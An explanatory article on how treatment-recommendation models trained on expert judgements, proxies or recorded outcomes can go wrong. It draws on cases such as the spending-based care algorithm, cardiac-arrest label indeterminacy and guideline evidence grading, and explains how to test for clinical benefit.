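# Training treatment recommenders on expert judgement: how the labels go wrong and how to test for clinical benefit

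## What a treatment recommender learns from expert judgement

A treatment recommender is software that takes a patient's details, such as age, diagnoses and test results, and proposes or ranks treatments. It is one kind of clinical decision support, which covers any program that helps health professionals decide how to care for a patient. Some recommenders handle a single narrow decision, such as how much diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed water) to give a patient with both heart and kidney failure. Others are language models that write a whole cancer treatment plan. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets that exclusion. One of the statutory criteria, which the law firm Hooper Lundy reproduces,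 is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on the recommendation. The clinician therefore still makes the decision, and the basis for the recommendation matters a good deal.

Some recommenders apply rules that people wrote by hand, but many now learn from labelled cases. A labelled case pairs a description of a patient with an answer, called the label, and training adjusts a mathematical function to reproduce the labels. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes this procedure for a program that reads photographs of the retina. The function has 22 million adjustable numbers, which start at random values. It computes a disease grade for an image, and the training procedure compares that grade with the one in the training set and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce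 the error. The procedure repeats these steps for every image, many times.

The same account applies to a treatment recommender, with patient records in place of photographs and treatments in place of grades. Training can reduce only the gap between the function's answer and the label. If the label is a clinician's choice, training moves the function towards that choice just as strongly when the choice is bad as when it is good.

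### Four sources of answers

A recommender's knowledge can come from published studies, which people turn into rules. Professional societies and health bodies have already done much of this work in clinical guidelines, which are consensus statements, often with decision trees, that take years to write. In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026), for example, the reference answer to a clinical question is a recommendation from NICE, which issues national guidance in England, and an AI judge (a model that grades another model's output) gives top marks to advice that is faithful to it.

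Clinicians can also label cases directly. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an expert panel rated every available treatment for each case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). The panel rated 29.5% of the treatments 5 or higher, and in some cases no treatment scored above 5, which a single "best treatment" label would have hidden. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for advising on cancer treatment that was trained by specialists at one New York hospital, also used cases that clinicians had labelled directly.

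A third possibility is to ask clinicians for probabilities. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied records of patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest. For many of them, doctors withdrew life support or another fatal event occurred before anyone could see whether the brain would recover. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. They used a seven-step scale from no chance to more likely than not.

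Finally, a recommender can learn from recorded outcomes, meaning what happened to patients after treatment. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) used hospital records to learn a rule for the diuretic decision above, without an expert naming the right dose for each patient.

Outcomes are the rarest of these sources, at least among language models. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) reviewed 789 published language-model evaluations that nominally concerned treatment, and found that 702 (88.9%) used guidelines or human opinion as the ground truth. They also found that, among the general-purpose medical models they surveyed, only those trained solely on electronic health records had learned from treatments paired with real outcomes.

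### A risk calculator and an image reader

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) compares two well-known medical models to explain "ground truth", the answer people score a model against. The comparison shows that the source of this answer matters. "Reference standard" is a more careful term, since the answer is not always true.

The surgical risk calculator of the American College of Surgeons uses 21 facts known before an operation to predict eight adverse outcomes, including death, within 30 days. Bilimoria, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Development and Evaluation of the Universal ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*, built it from data on 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals, of whom 18,909 died. Trained reviewers at each hospital identified these outcomes from the medical record or by contacting the patient after discharge, so the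 forecasts could be checked against what happened. On the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what occurred, the calculator scored 0.011 for death, against 0.0132 for a forecast that gives every patient the same average risk.

Outsiders can run the same check by counting outcomes, without having to persuade the calculator's makers of anything. *Hope for the best, but prepare for the worst* did so for abdominoplasty (removal of loose abdominal skin) in people who had lost a great deal of weight. It found that the calculator underestimated complications, readmissions and returns to the operating theatre, possibly because massive weight loss is not one of its inputs.

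The image reader, built by Gulshan and colleagues, detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. No later event settles a photograph's grade, so experts had to supply it. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded 128,175 training images, and the reference standard for the final test was the majority vote of seven or eight board-certified ophthalmologists. At one setting, the program flagged 90.3% of the images in the larger test set that the majority thought needed referral, and cleared 98.1% of the rest. These are good results, but they measure agreement with the majority vote. If most of the panel overlooks a faint lesion, a program that also overlooks it is marked correct. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that the program may do worse on subtle findings that most ophthalmologists would not identify.

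A recommender that learns from clinicians' choices is in the same position as the image reader, and arguably a worse one, because the photograph at least shows the lesion, while the record at the moment of choosing doesn't show what a drug will do to the patient. The risk calculator has a similar difficulty. It estimates what happens to people who have the operation but not what would happen to the same people without it, so a surgeon cannot derive a recommendation from it.

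### The outcome under each treatment

Statisticians write Y(*a*) for the outcome that a patient would have under treatment *a*. Each patient has one such outcome for every treatment being considered, and the choice of treatment matters to that patient only if these outcomes differ.

Miguel Hernán and James Robins, in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), introduce the idea with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Suppose we somehow know that he would have lived without it. Then Y(transplant) is death, Y(no transplant) is survival, and the operation killed him. Hera has the same operation and lives, but she would have lived anyway, so it had no effect on her survival. The book then lists both outcomes for 20 members of Zeus's family. Ten die if everyone has the transplant, and ten die if nobody does, so the average effect is zero. Yet the operation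 kills six of the 20 and saves six others. A recommender that gave the transplant only to the six people it saves would reduce the deaths to four. To identify those six, the recommender would need effect modifiers, which are patient traits that change how much better one treatment is than another.

Training on expert choices estimates how likely an expert is to pick treatment *a* for a patient with details *x*, but the patient needs the treatment with the best expected outcome Y(a) given *x*. If a surgeon transplants everybody, a model trained on that surgeon's decisions could match them perfectly, and ten out of 20 patients could still die. The expert's choice and the best treatment coincide if experts already choose the best treatment for each kind of patient. That may well be so in some fields, but more labels from the same experts cannot test it.

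Many published studies compare a recommender's output only with the expert's choice. In *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026), for example, clinical assessors compared a breast-cancer recommender's output with a hospital team's treatment plans, which served as the ground truth. The assessors could also mark an extra suggestion as clinically appropriate, which is sensible but still relies on expert opinion.

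Such teams can't look up the best Y(a). Zeus's second outcome was known only through divine revelation, and a real patient's outcome is observed only under the treatment actually given. Kaul and Khurshid discuss a case that illustrates the problem. An 87-year-old woman had swollen ankles, a side effect of her heart drug diltiazem, and was taking the diuretic furosemide for the swelling. The furosemide worsened her low potassium. Her physician replaced the diltiazem, cut the furosemide, and successfully treated both the heart condition and the swelling. OpenEvidence, a commercial system that answers from guidelines and other authoritative documents, proposed more furosemide and two additional drugs. The physician's reasoning looks much better, but the case report contains only her outcome under the physician's plan. Her outcome under OpenEvidence's plan has to be inferred from pharmacology.

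Kaul and Khurshid point out that clinicians, too, never see how their patients would have fared on a different treatment, which limits what they can learn from their own practice. An expert label is therefore a judgement about a comparison the expert has not observed. Average outcomes are easier to learn. A randomised trial estimates the average Y(a) under each treatment by giving the treatments to comparable groups. Ordinary records can also yield estimates, but only under assumptions. One is that no unmeasured factor influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, which Gutman and colleagues stress no data can test.

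### Labels that agree and are wrong

Reliability is how closely repeated judgements of the same case agree, whether they come from one person on different days or from several people. Validity is how well the judgements measure what they are meant to measure. Teams usually report reliability because they can compute it from the labels alone.

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared specialists' majority grades with the grades they reached after discussion. Three retina specialists graded photographs separately, then met to resolve every disagreement. The majority of their separate grades matched the final grades closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but missed 11.9% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. The errors in the majority grades also hid an improvement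 in a grading program. When the program was scored against those grades, giving it sharper images brought no clear benefit at the mildest threshold of disease. When it was scored against the final grades, sharper images raised its accuracy, measured as the area under the curve (where 1 is perfect), from 0.930 to 0.986.

Closer review fixed those labels, but it may not fix labels for treatments. In the 1980s doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats. Maloney (1989) cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking them. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats. Nobody seems to have measured how closely doctors agreed about prescribing them after a heart attack, but a panel of the time could easily have produced consistent labels in their favour. Then a trial randomised such patients to drug or placebo. The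 American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that after a year 96% of the placebo group were free of cardiac arrest or death from arrhythmia, against 93% of those on the drugs. Face-to-face discussion would not have uncovered this, because all the doctors would have shared the plausible premise that suppressing irregular beats helped patients.

Clinical benefit is how much using the model improves patients' outcomes compared with care without it. In the notation above, it is the average Y(care with the model) minus the average Y(care without it), scored so that higher is better. It therefore depends on whether clinicians follow the model's advice and on what they would have done without it. A model that accurately reproduces good specialists' judgement may add almost no benefit in the hospital where those specialists work, but quite a lot in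 a clinic that has no specialists.

### Why teams use expert labels anyway

Outcomes take time to observe. The surgical calculator now uses data from over 4.3 million operations, but it predicts outcomes only up to 30 days after surgery. The American College of Surgeons' *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions* explains that this is because the programme behind it collects complications for only that long. A cancer recommender trained on five-year survival would learn from treatment choices at least five years old.

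Outcomes are also missing, and not at random. In the cardiac-arrest data of Shen and colleagues, 1,429 of 2,497 patients had no usable outcome. Researchers have sometimes counted every death after withdrawal of life support as a failure to recover, but a model trained that way largely learns when doctors used to withdraw life support. An expert's guess is a better label here than the recorded death, because the expert was at least estimating the right quantity, Y(continued treatment). Shen and colleagues still do not call the guesses ground truth. They found that bringing their model closer to the experts on patients whose outcomes could not be known generally made it less accurate on patients whose outcomes were known.

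Outcome data also covers only the treatments that patients received in the past. If no patient of a certain kind ever got a drug, the records cannot show how such patients do on it, but an expert who has read a recent trial can at least offer an opinion. Kaul and Khurshid want the field to move towards outcome data, but they expect the shift to take years. They concede that most medical databases are not ready for large-scale training and that randomised trials have their own flaws, such as dropouts and unrepresentative patients.

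A team that starts from expert judgement first has to decide what its label should represent, because every later step depends on that choice. It then turns published studies into rules and weights, collects judgements from clinicians, and measures how much the clinicians disagree before merging their answers. Language models may write or grade some of the labels. To test the model, the team checks how well it agrees with clinicians, which takes little effort, and then uses recorded patient outcomes. Prospective trials come last because that is when the model's advice starts to affect patients.

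## Choosing what the label stands for

A hypothetical recommender helps general practitioners choose a first antidepressant. One training case describes a 46-year-old woman who sleeps badly and has lost weight, and its label is "mirtazapine". The label could mean that a psychiatrist would choose mirtazapine for her, that her own doctor prescribed it, that she kept collecting it from the pharmacy, or that she recovered on it. The training procedure is the same for all four meanings, but the resulting recommenders could give quite different advice.

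### Four things a label can mean

If the label is the treatment an expert or panel prefers, a perfect model would predict what they would choose for any new patient. It would repeat the experts' shared mistakes. It would also be limited by the case summary, because a psychiatrist who reads one page can't consider what the page leaves out. An expert may prefer a drug because it works better, because it is cheaper or out of habit, and the label does not record which. This kind of label is defensible when the aim is to bring specialist judgement to clinics without specialists, and when trials already support what the specialists do.

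Records of the treatment given are much cheaper, because hospitals already keep them. A perfect model of these records predicts what doctors prescribe, which depends on their judgement but also on what the pharmacy stocked, what the insurer would pay for and what the patient refused. Such a model is fine for forecasting how much of a drug a hospital will need, or for catching an order that looks like a mistake. As a recommender, it shows a doctor what doctors usually do, which she probably knows already.

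A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Pharmacy refills are a proxy for getting better, and suppression of abnormal heartbeats was a proxy for survival when doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide. A model that learns a proxy perfectly also learns every difference between the proxy and the real target. These differences do the most harm when they are larger for some patients than for others. A proxy is defensible if the real target would take too long to observe and somebody has measured how far the proxy differs from it in the kinds of patients who will use the model.

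If the label is a patient outcome, a perfect model predicts how patients fare on the treatments they received. This is closest to what a patient wants to know, but it doesn't by itself show how treatments compare, partly because the reasons for choosing a treatment also affect the outcome (confounding by indication). Outcomes make good labels when they matter to patients, occur soon after treatment, and are recorded for nearly everyone. The surgical risk calculator's 30-day complications come close to meeting these criteria.

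### Spending in place of need

The best-known failure of a proxy label in medicine involves software that ranks patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments to people with complicated illnesses. American health systems use such software because places are expensive. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) obtained the scores, inputs and training label of one widely used commercial product. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

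Ideally, places in the programme would go to the people it would help most. Developers instead target the people who need the most care, and measure need by next year's medical spending, which insurance claims record precisely. The label is therefore two steps away from benefit before training starts.

The software predicted spending well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The software did not use race as an input, but the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated Black patients' illness. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction that replaced healthier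 White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models with the same method and inputs, changing only the label. With total spending as the label, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. With avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) the figure was 21.0%, and with the number of chronic conditions that flared up it was 26.7%. Each model predicted the other two labels reasonably well, so a team that looked only at overall accuracy could easily have thought the choice unimportant. The doctors who made the final enrolment decisions corrected little of the error. Among the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had followed the score alone.

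The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined health with spending. Under the original label, Black patients in the manufacturer's data had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The case has since become a standard example. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses it to illustrate the question of whether a model's prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits it to examine which inputs a model should have when its label is a proxy. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on it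 and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have passed spending as a label. That seems right if the check pools all patients. But the comparison that exposed the problem, of how ill patients with the same score were in each group, is also a validity check, and any team with health records can run it. The repaired label still stands for need, and the study did not test whether the neediest patients benefit most from the programme.

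### Grades in place of pain

An expert's grade can be a proxy too. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the five-level Kellgren–Lawrence scale, developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation was that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

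In 2021 researchers tested this explanation by changing the label. They trained a neural network mainly to predict patients' reported pain scores from their X-rays alone. They used 25,049 observations of 2,877 people for training and tuning, and tested the network on 1,295 others. In the test group, Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap only to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it to 6.1. The X-rays evidently contained signs of painful damage that the grades did not capture. A model trained to copy the grades would have missed those signs too, however many radiologists had agreed on each grade.

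The choice of training patients also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with about 4.9 times for networks trained on diverse datasets of the same size.

The network still predicts pain in an individual knee poorly. Its score accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, and the grades for only 10%. Nobody could say which features of the X-ray it was using. The researchers also simulated a rule for considering knee replacement. Using the network's score instead of the grade doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%. They had no data on whether the additional operations would relieve pain. A report of current pain doesn't show how the knee would feel with the operation and without it, which a treatment recommender has to predict.

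### Outcomes that a decision hides

Both cases give a reason to train on outcomes instead of expert judgements or proxies, but past decisions often determine whose outcomes are observed. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a patient has a test result only if a doctor orders the test.

When doctors see no chance that a patient in a coma after cardiac arrest will wake, for example, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support, and nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. Doctors who trust a model trained on these deaths then withdraw life support from similar patients, who also die, and the new records appear to confirm the model's predictions. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*,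 call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and note that doctors' own experience can mislead them in the same way.

The timing suggests that the worry is real. At the study hospital, the patients who woke took a median of 47 hours, but a quarter of the withdrawals of life support for poor neurological prospects came within 37 hours of the arrest. Of 2,391 patients, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 1,431 died in circumstances that hid whether they could have recovered. The recorded outcomes therefore show only that the share of all patients with the potential to recover was between 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have.

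Elmer and colleagues asked 38 specialists to estimate the chance of recovery in the 1,431 unknown cases, and Shen and colleagues later used the same estimates. The specialists reviewed each case in small groups but gave their estimates separately. In 913 cases (63.8%), at least one specialist put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, a threshold that earlier research had found clinicians care about. As a check, the specialists also reviewed 30 patients who had recovered, without being told so, and no estimate for these patients fell below the "good chance" category of 25% to 50%. This is reassuring about clear recoveries but gives little evidence about estimates near 1%, where the decisions are made. In the unknown cases, the specialists also knew that the patient had died, and they had developed their judgement without ever seeing how such patients fare on continued treatment.

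### Ten ways to label the same patients

A team that wants to train a model on such data has to do something with the unknown cases. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, tried ten options. They use "label indeterminacy" for a situation in which some true labels are unknowable and developers have no principled way to choose among the methods of filling them in. Their data covered 2,676 cardiac-arrest patients, of whom 1,650 died after withdrawal of life support. The ten models differed only in how they handled those 1,650 patients. Six of the options show the range:

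| How training handled the 1,650 patients | What this assumes | Share of them given a 1% chance or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | Patients with known outcomes are representative | 30.1% |
| Count them all as not recovering | Every withdrawal was correct | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient with a known one | A similar enough patient exists, and the measure of similarity is right | 23.4% |
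| Use every expert's estimate | All experts deserve equal weight | 6.7% |
| Use only the most optimistic expert's estimate | The optimist is right | 0.6% |
| Use experts only where all of them put the chance at 1% or less | Experts who agree are right | 43.9% |

The ten models performed almost equally well on patients with known outcomes, with areas under the curve between 0.921 and 0.927. An ordinary test would therefore have passed all of them and given no reason to prefer one. Yet for 323 of the 1,650 patients (19.6%), at least one model estimated the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another estimated it at above 10%. Rescaling the probabilities would not fix this, because the models also ranked the patients differently, with 74 people in the bottom third according to one model and the top third according to another.

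For the expert-based rows, Schoeffer and colleagues also chose how to turn the ranges the experts had picked into single numbers. They used each range's upper limit, so "5% to 10%" became 10%. That is reasonable if one fears giving up on patients too early, but it raises the predictions.

They recommend that developers report how they made their labels, why they chose that method, and which of its assumptions nobody can verify. They also suggest predicting something knowable instead, such as how experts judged similar patients in the past. The label would again be expert opinion, but the doctor would see it presented as opinion, which seems more honest than calling the same number a chance of recovery.

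### Keeping known outcomes and estimates apart

Shen and colleagues used both kinds of label without pretending that they were the same. They had recorded outcomes for 1,068 patients and expert estimates for the 1,429 uncertain cases. Withdrawal of life support had hidden the outcome in 867 of these cases, and organ failure or another arrest in 562. The researchers converted the experts' ratings of each case to probabilities and averaged them. Training then minimised a sum of two errors:

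*L* = *L*(known) + λ × *L*(expert)

Here *L*(known) is the model's error against recorded outcomes, *L*(expert) is the average squared gap between the model's probability and the experts' average, and λ sets how much weight *L*(expert) gets. A separate weight makes mistakes on patients with known poor outcomes count for more.

With λ at zero, the model had an area under the curve of 0.882 and a Brier score of 0.116 on the known cases, but its probabilities for the uncertain cases differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points. At a strong setting, with λ at 4 and the extra weight at 32, that gap shrank to about 5 points. The area under the curve hardly changed, at 0.884, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients. The Brier score, where lower is better, rose to 0.407. About 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered, so a forecast of 68% for every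 one of them would score roughly 0.22, which is better than the strongly adjusted model's score.

Some of this damage probably comes from the extra weight on poor outcomes, not from the experts. Shen and colleagues also trained a different type of model, based on decision trees, that simply used the experts' average as the label for each uncertain case. This model lost much less accuracy in moving closer to the experts. Compared with the same type of model trained on known outcomes alone, its Brier score worsened from 0.120 to 0.173, while its average gap from the experts fell from about 41 points to 16.

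A model can also agree closely with the experts by giving almost every patient a low estimate, because most of the experts' estimates were very low. The strongly adjusted model did roughly this, even for patients whom every expert had given more than a 1% chance.

One model can't fit both kinds of label, probably because the experts saw brain scans and recordings of brain activity, while the model was given nine basic facts, such as age, heart rhythm and early response to pain. Two patients with identical inputs could look very different to an expert. Richer inputs might therefore ease the conflict, but they would not show what would have happened to the patients who died. Hospitals in countries where law or custom rules out withdrawing life support can supply some of these missing outcomes, though Elmer and colleagues warn that doctors there may still treat apparently hopeless patients less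 intensively.

For now, Shen and colleagues treat the balance as a design choice that depends on the clinical harm each kind of error does. In this setting, a probability that is too low could lead to the death of someone who would have woken, and one that is too high could prolong treatment that has no prospect of success.

### A written definition

The team with the antidepressant recommender can avoid much of this confusion by writing its definition down before anyone labels a case. It might read as follows:

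- Population: adults under 65 in general practice with newly diagnosed moderate or severe depression, who have agreed to take an antidepressant and have taken none in the past year. The definition excludes pregnancy and bipolar disorder.
- Options: sertraline, escitalopram or mirtazapine, each started at the usual dose, with later changes left to the doctor.
- Outcome: remission, meaning a score below 5 on the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression questionnaire that the patient fills in.
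- Time horizon: 12 weeks after the first prescription, whether or not the patient is still taking the drug.
- Who judges: three psychiatrists, working separately, estimate the probability of remission under each option. They see only what the general practitioner knew on the day, and do not know which drug the patient received or how she fared.

So each psychiatrist gives three probabilities per patient instead of naming a drug. If they had been asked for a favourite drug, price and habit would have influenced the answer, and cases where the three options barely differ would have been hidden. Counting refills would have been quicker, but some people stop collecting a drug because they feel well, and others keep collecting one that does little for them. The psychiatrists are not told how the patients fared, because the cardiac-arrest specialists knew their patients' outcomes and this may have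 biased their estimates.

If the patient returns the questionnaire at 12 weeks, the team stores her score in its own column beside the drug she took and never overwrites it with an estimate. If she doesn't return it, the team leaves the column empty rather than writing "not recovered", since some patients skip the appointment because they are better. The label doesn't cover side effects such as weight gain, so the recommender could favour a drug that many patients would rather not take. The team should either add a second label for side effects or tell doctors that the ranking ignores them.

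## Turning published studies into rules and weights

Before consulting psychiatrists, the antidepressant team may turn published trial findings into rules, such as "if the patient sleeps badly, prefer mirtazapine", often with points attached. Rules are attractive because they can label thousands of training cases in seconds, but a mistake in one rule is repeated in every case it applies to.

The procedure is to frame the question, search for studies, grade the evidence, extract the effect sizes, write the rules, set their weights, and record the source and date of each rule. Each step has its own possible errors, and the most serious one occurs at extraction.

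### The question and the search

Reviewers define a clinical question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). *Core GRADE 1*, which opens a 2025 *BMJ* series on grading evidence, gives detailed guidance on this step. The team's written definition already covers all four elements, with each of the three drugs compared with the other two. The comparison is easy to leave out, as in "Does mirtazapine work for people who sleep badly?", and a search on that question will return studies that can't be used to decide which drug to give.

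Even a perfect search finds only what has been made public. If a company publishes the three trials in which its drug did better and withholds the three in which it did worse, the rule will favour the drug. *Core GRADE 4* (2025) advises suspecting publication bias when the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies. Trial registries help because they list trials that never reached a journal.

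The trials may also have enrolled unusual patients. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) point out in *The risks of risk assessment* that strict entry criteria and small samples make trial data less than ideal for predicting how individuals will fare under each treatment. A trial that excludes heavy drinkers is weak evidence about a practice where many depressed patients drink heavily. Other data can partly make up for these limits. For example, PETRUSHKA, a tool for choosing antidepressants, combines trial data with registry data.

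Double counting is harder to notice. One trial can appear in its own paper, in a pooled analysis and in two guidelines that cite the analysis, so a reader who counts documents will find four sources in favour. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, found that the major cardiology guidelines had a median of 38 versions each, including translations. A program that collects documents in bulk could easily include the same advice many times. The remedy is to trace every claim back to the trials behind it and count the trials.

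### Grading the evidence

GRADE is the most widely used system for rating how far evidence can be trusted. Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have a high risk of bias, disagree with each other, give imprecise results, or have patients or comparisons that don't match the review question. They also lower it if unpublished trials are probably missing. They can raise it when well-conducted non-randomised studies show a very large effect.

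Suppose three randomised trials compare mirtazapine with sertraline. The certainty of the evidence starts at high. It drops to moderate because all three trials recruited from hospital clinics, while the team's patients are in general practice. It drops again to low because the interval around the pooled result runs from 5 percentage points fewer remissions to 12 points more. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers this last judgement and the earlier choice of what the rating should be about. That choice can change the rating, because reviewers can be fairly sure that a drug has some effect but quite unsure that the effect is large enough to matter.

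Moving from evidence to a recommendation is a separate step, covered in *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025). A guideline panel also weighs harms, costs and what patients want, so it can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence. A team that takes its rules from guidelines, as many do, therefore needs to check both the strength of each recommendation and the evidence behind it.

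That evidence is often thin, as reviews of guidelines in three specialties found:

| Guidelines | Recommendations | Best-supported | Least-supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| European and American cardiology, 2013–2024 | 10,923 | 14% rest on several randomised trials or one large one | 46% are in the lowest level, "expert opinion" |
| European cancer guidelines current in late 2022 | 1,823 | 30% rest on a large, sound randomised trial or a pooled analysis of such trials | 49% have no randomised trial behind them |
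| Infectious disease, the 32 guidelines that allow expert opinion | 1,465 | not given | 30% rest on expert opinion or on a level that includes it |

The cardiology figures come from Gomes and colleagues, who put the lowest level at 51% of European recommendations and 35% of American ones. The name "expert opinion" slightly understates the evidence at this level. The European definition, quoted in *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* (the source of the last row), also includes small studies, retrospective studies and registries. Half of the 32 infectious-disease guidelines also combine opinion and weak studies in one level, so a rule-writer can't tell from the grade whether a recommendation is based on any data.

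The cancer figures come from *Levels of evidence and grades of recommendation* (Skelin, Perkov-Stipičin and colleagues, 2024). Recommendations about drugs had better evidence than the rest, with 42% at the top level, which is good news for treatment recommenders. But the share of the strongest recommendations without a randomised trial behind them rose from 29% in the previous versions of the guidelines to 37%. For gestational trophoblastic disease, a rare group of pregnancy-related tumours, 94% of the recommendations had the strongest grade and none had top-level evidence. Large trials are hard to run in such a rare disease, and the advice may well be right, but a team that converted grades into weights would give it more weight than most advice from large trials.

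A drug may receive a high evidence category even if its trial used the wrong comparison. *Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories* (Glaus, Meier and colleagues, 2026) examined 110 approved uses of cancer drugs that the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American guideline body, recommends. The proper comparison for each patient group was the standard treatment named by a German public committee. Only 51% of the uses had at least one patient group in which a trial had tested the drug against that standard, and 27% had a group that relied on a trial with no comparison. On average, the NCCN's top category went to 46% of groups with the proper comparison and 40% of those with an improper one, a difference that could easily be chance. One two-drug treatment for melanoma reached the top category after a trial against a single drug, although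 the standard treatment was already a pair of drugs. That trial can't show whether patients do better on the new pair than on the old one.

### Predictors and effect modifiers

Missing comparisons lead to the central error in this kind of work. Suppose a trait T, which half of all patients have, goes with poorer results on treatment A:

| | Helped by A | Helped by B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
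| Patients with T | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Patients without T | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

Someone who reads only studies of A correctly reports that it helps 40% of patients with T and 60% of those without, then writes the rule "if T, avoid A". Patients with T now get B, which helps 30% of them, and patients without T still get A. If half of all patients have T, the rule helps 45% of patients overall, while giving everyone A would have helped 50%.

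People with T do worse whatever they take, so T is a predictor of outcome, often called a prognostic factor. It is not an effect modifier here, because A is better than B by 10 points in both groups. In the notation used earlier, a predictor changes the expected Y(A), while an effect modifier changes the expected difference Y(A) − Y(B). That difference cannot be estimated from studies of A alone, however many there are.

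If B instead helped 50% of the patients with T, the same rule would be a good one and help 55% of patients overall. If B helped 38% of them, T would be an effect modifier, since A's lead would shrink from 10 points to 2, but A would still be the better choice unless B had fewer side effects or cost less. So a rule needs evidence that the trait changes the difference between the treatments by enough to alter the choice.

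Researchers make the same mistake with real treatments. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 models that predict how patients fare on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 studies included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

One model predicted deaths from pneumonia, and its makers hoped to use it to identify low-risk patients who could be treated at home. It rated people with asthma as low-risk because, in the past, they had often received intensive hospital care and did well as a result. Sending them home would have removed that care. *From algorithms to action* (2022) makes the general point about cancer, where a typical rule is to give chemotherapy only to patients with a high predicted risk of recurrence. A model can be accurate under past treatment habits and still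 do harm when doctors use it to change those habits. The American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models does not screen out such models.

Predictors can still help in choosing treatments. If a drug cuts everyone's risk of death by a fifth, it saves 10 in 100 patients whose risk is 50% and one in 100 whose risk is 5%. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, call this risk magnification. If the drug is also unpleasant or dangerous, it makes sense to keep it for the first group. This approach works when the relative effect is known from trials and stays roughly constant across patients, and when the predicted risk is the risk without the drug. The pneumonia model did not meet that last condition.

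It also shows that effect modification depends on the scale. In the table above, A's lead is 10 points in both groups, but as a ratio it is 1.33 with T and 1.2 without. Selby and colleagues recommend checking both scales and consider the absolute difference more important for patients, so a team should extract both absolute and relative effects from every study. The standard GRADE results table gives both, along with the certainty of the evidence, for each important outcome, including harms, according to a summary from the *BMJ* reproduced by HIFA (2025), a health-information forum.

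The number beside a treatment in a published risk model does not measure the treatment's effect, so it does not belong in that table. In a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke, which van Geloven and colleagues discuss, a woman on blood-pressure drugs has a predicted five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the entry for the drugs lowers her predicted risk to 8%. This is probably because doctors prescribe the drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, so the lower figure is not evidence that she would be safer without them.

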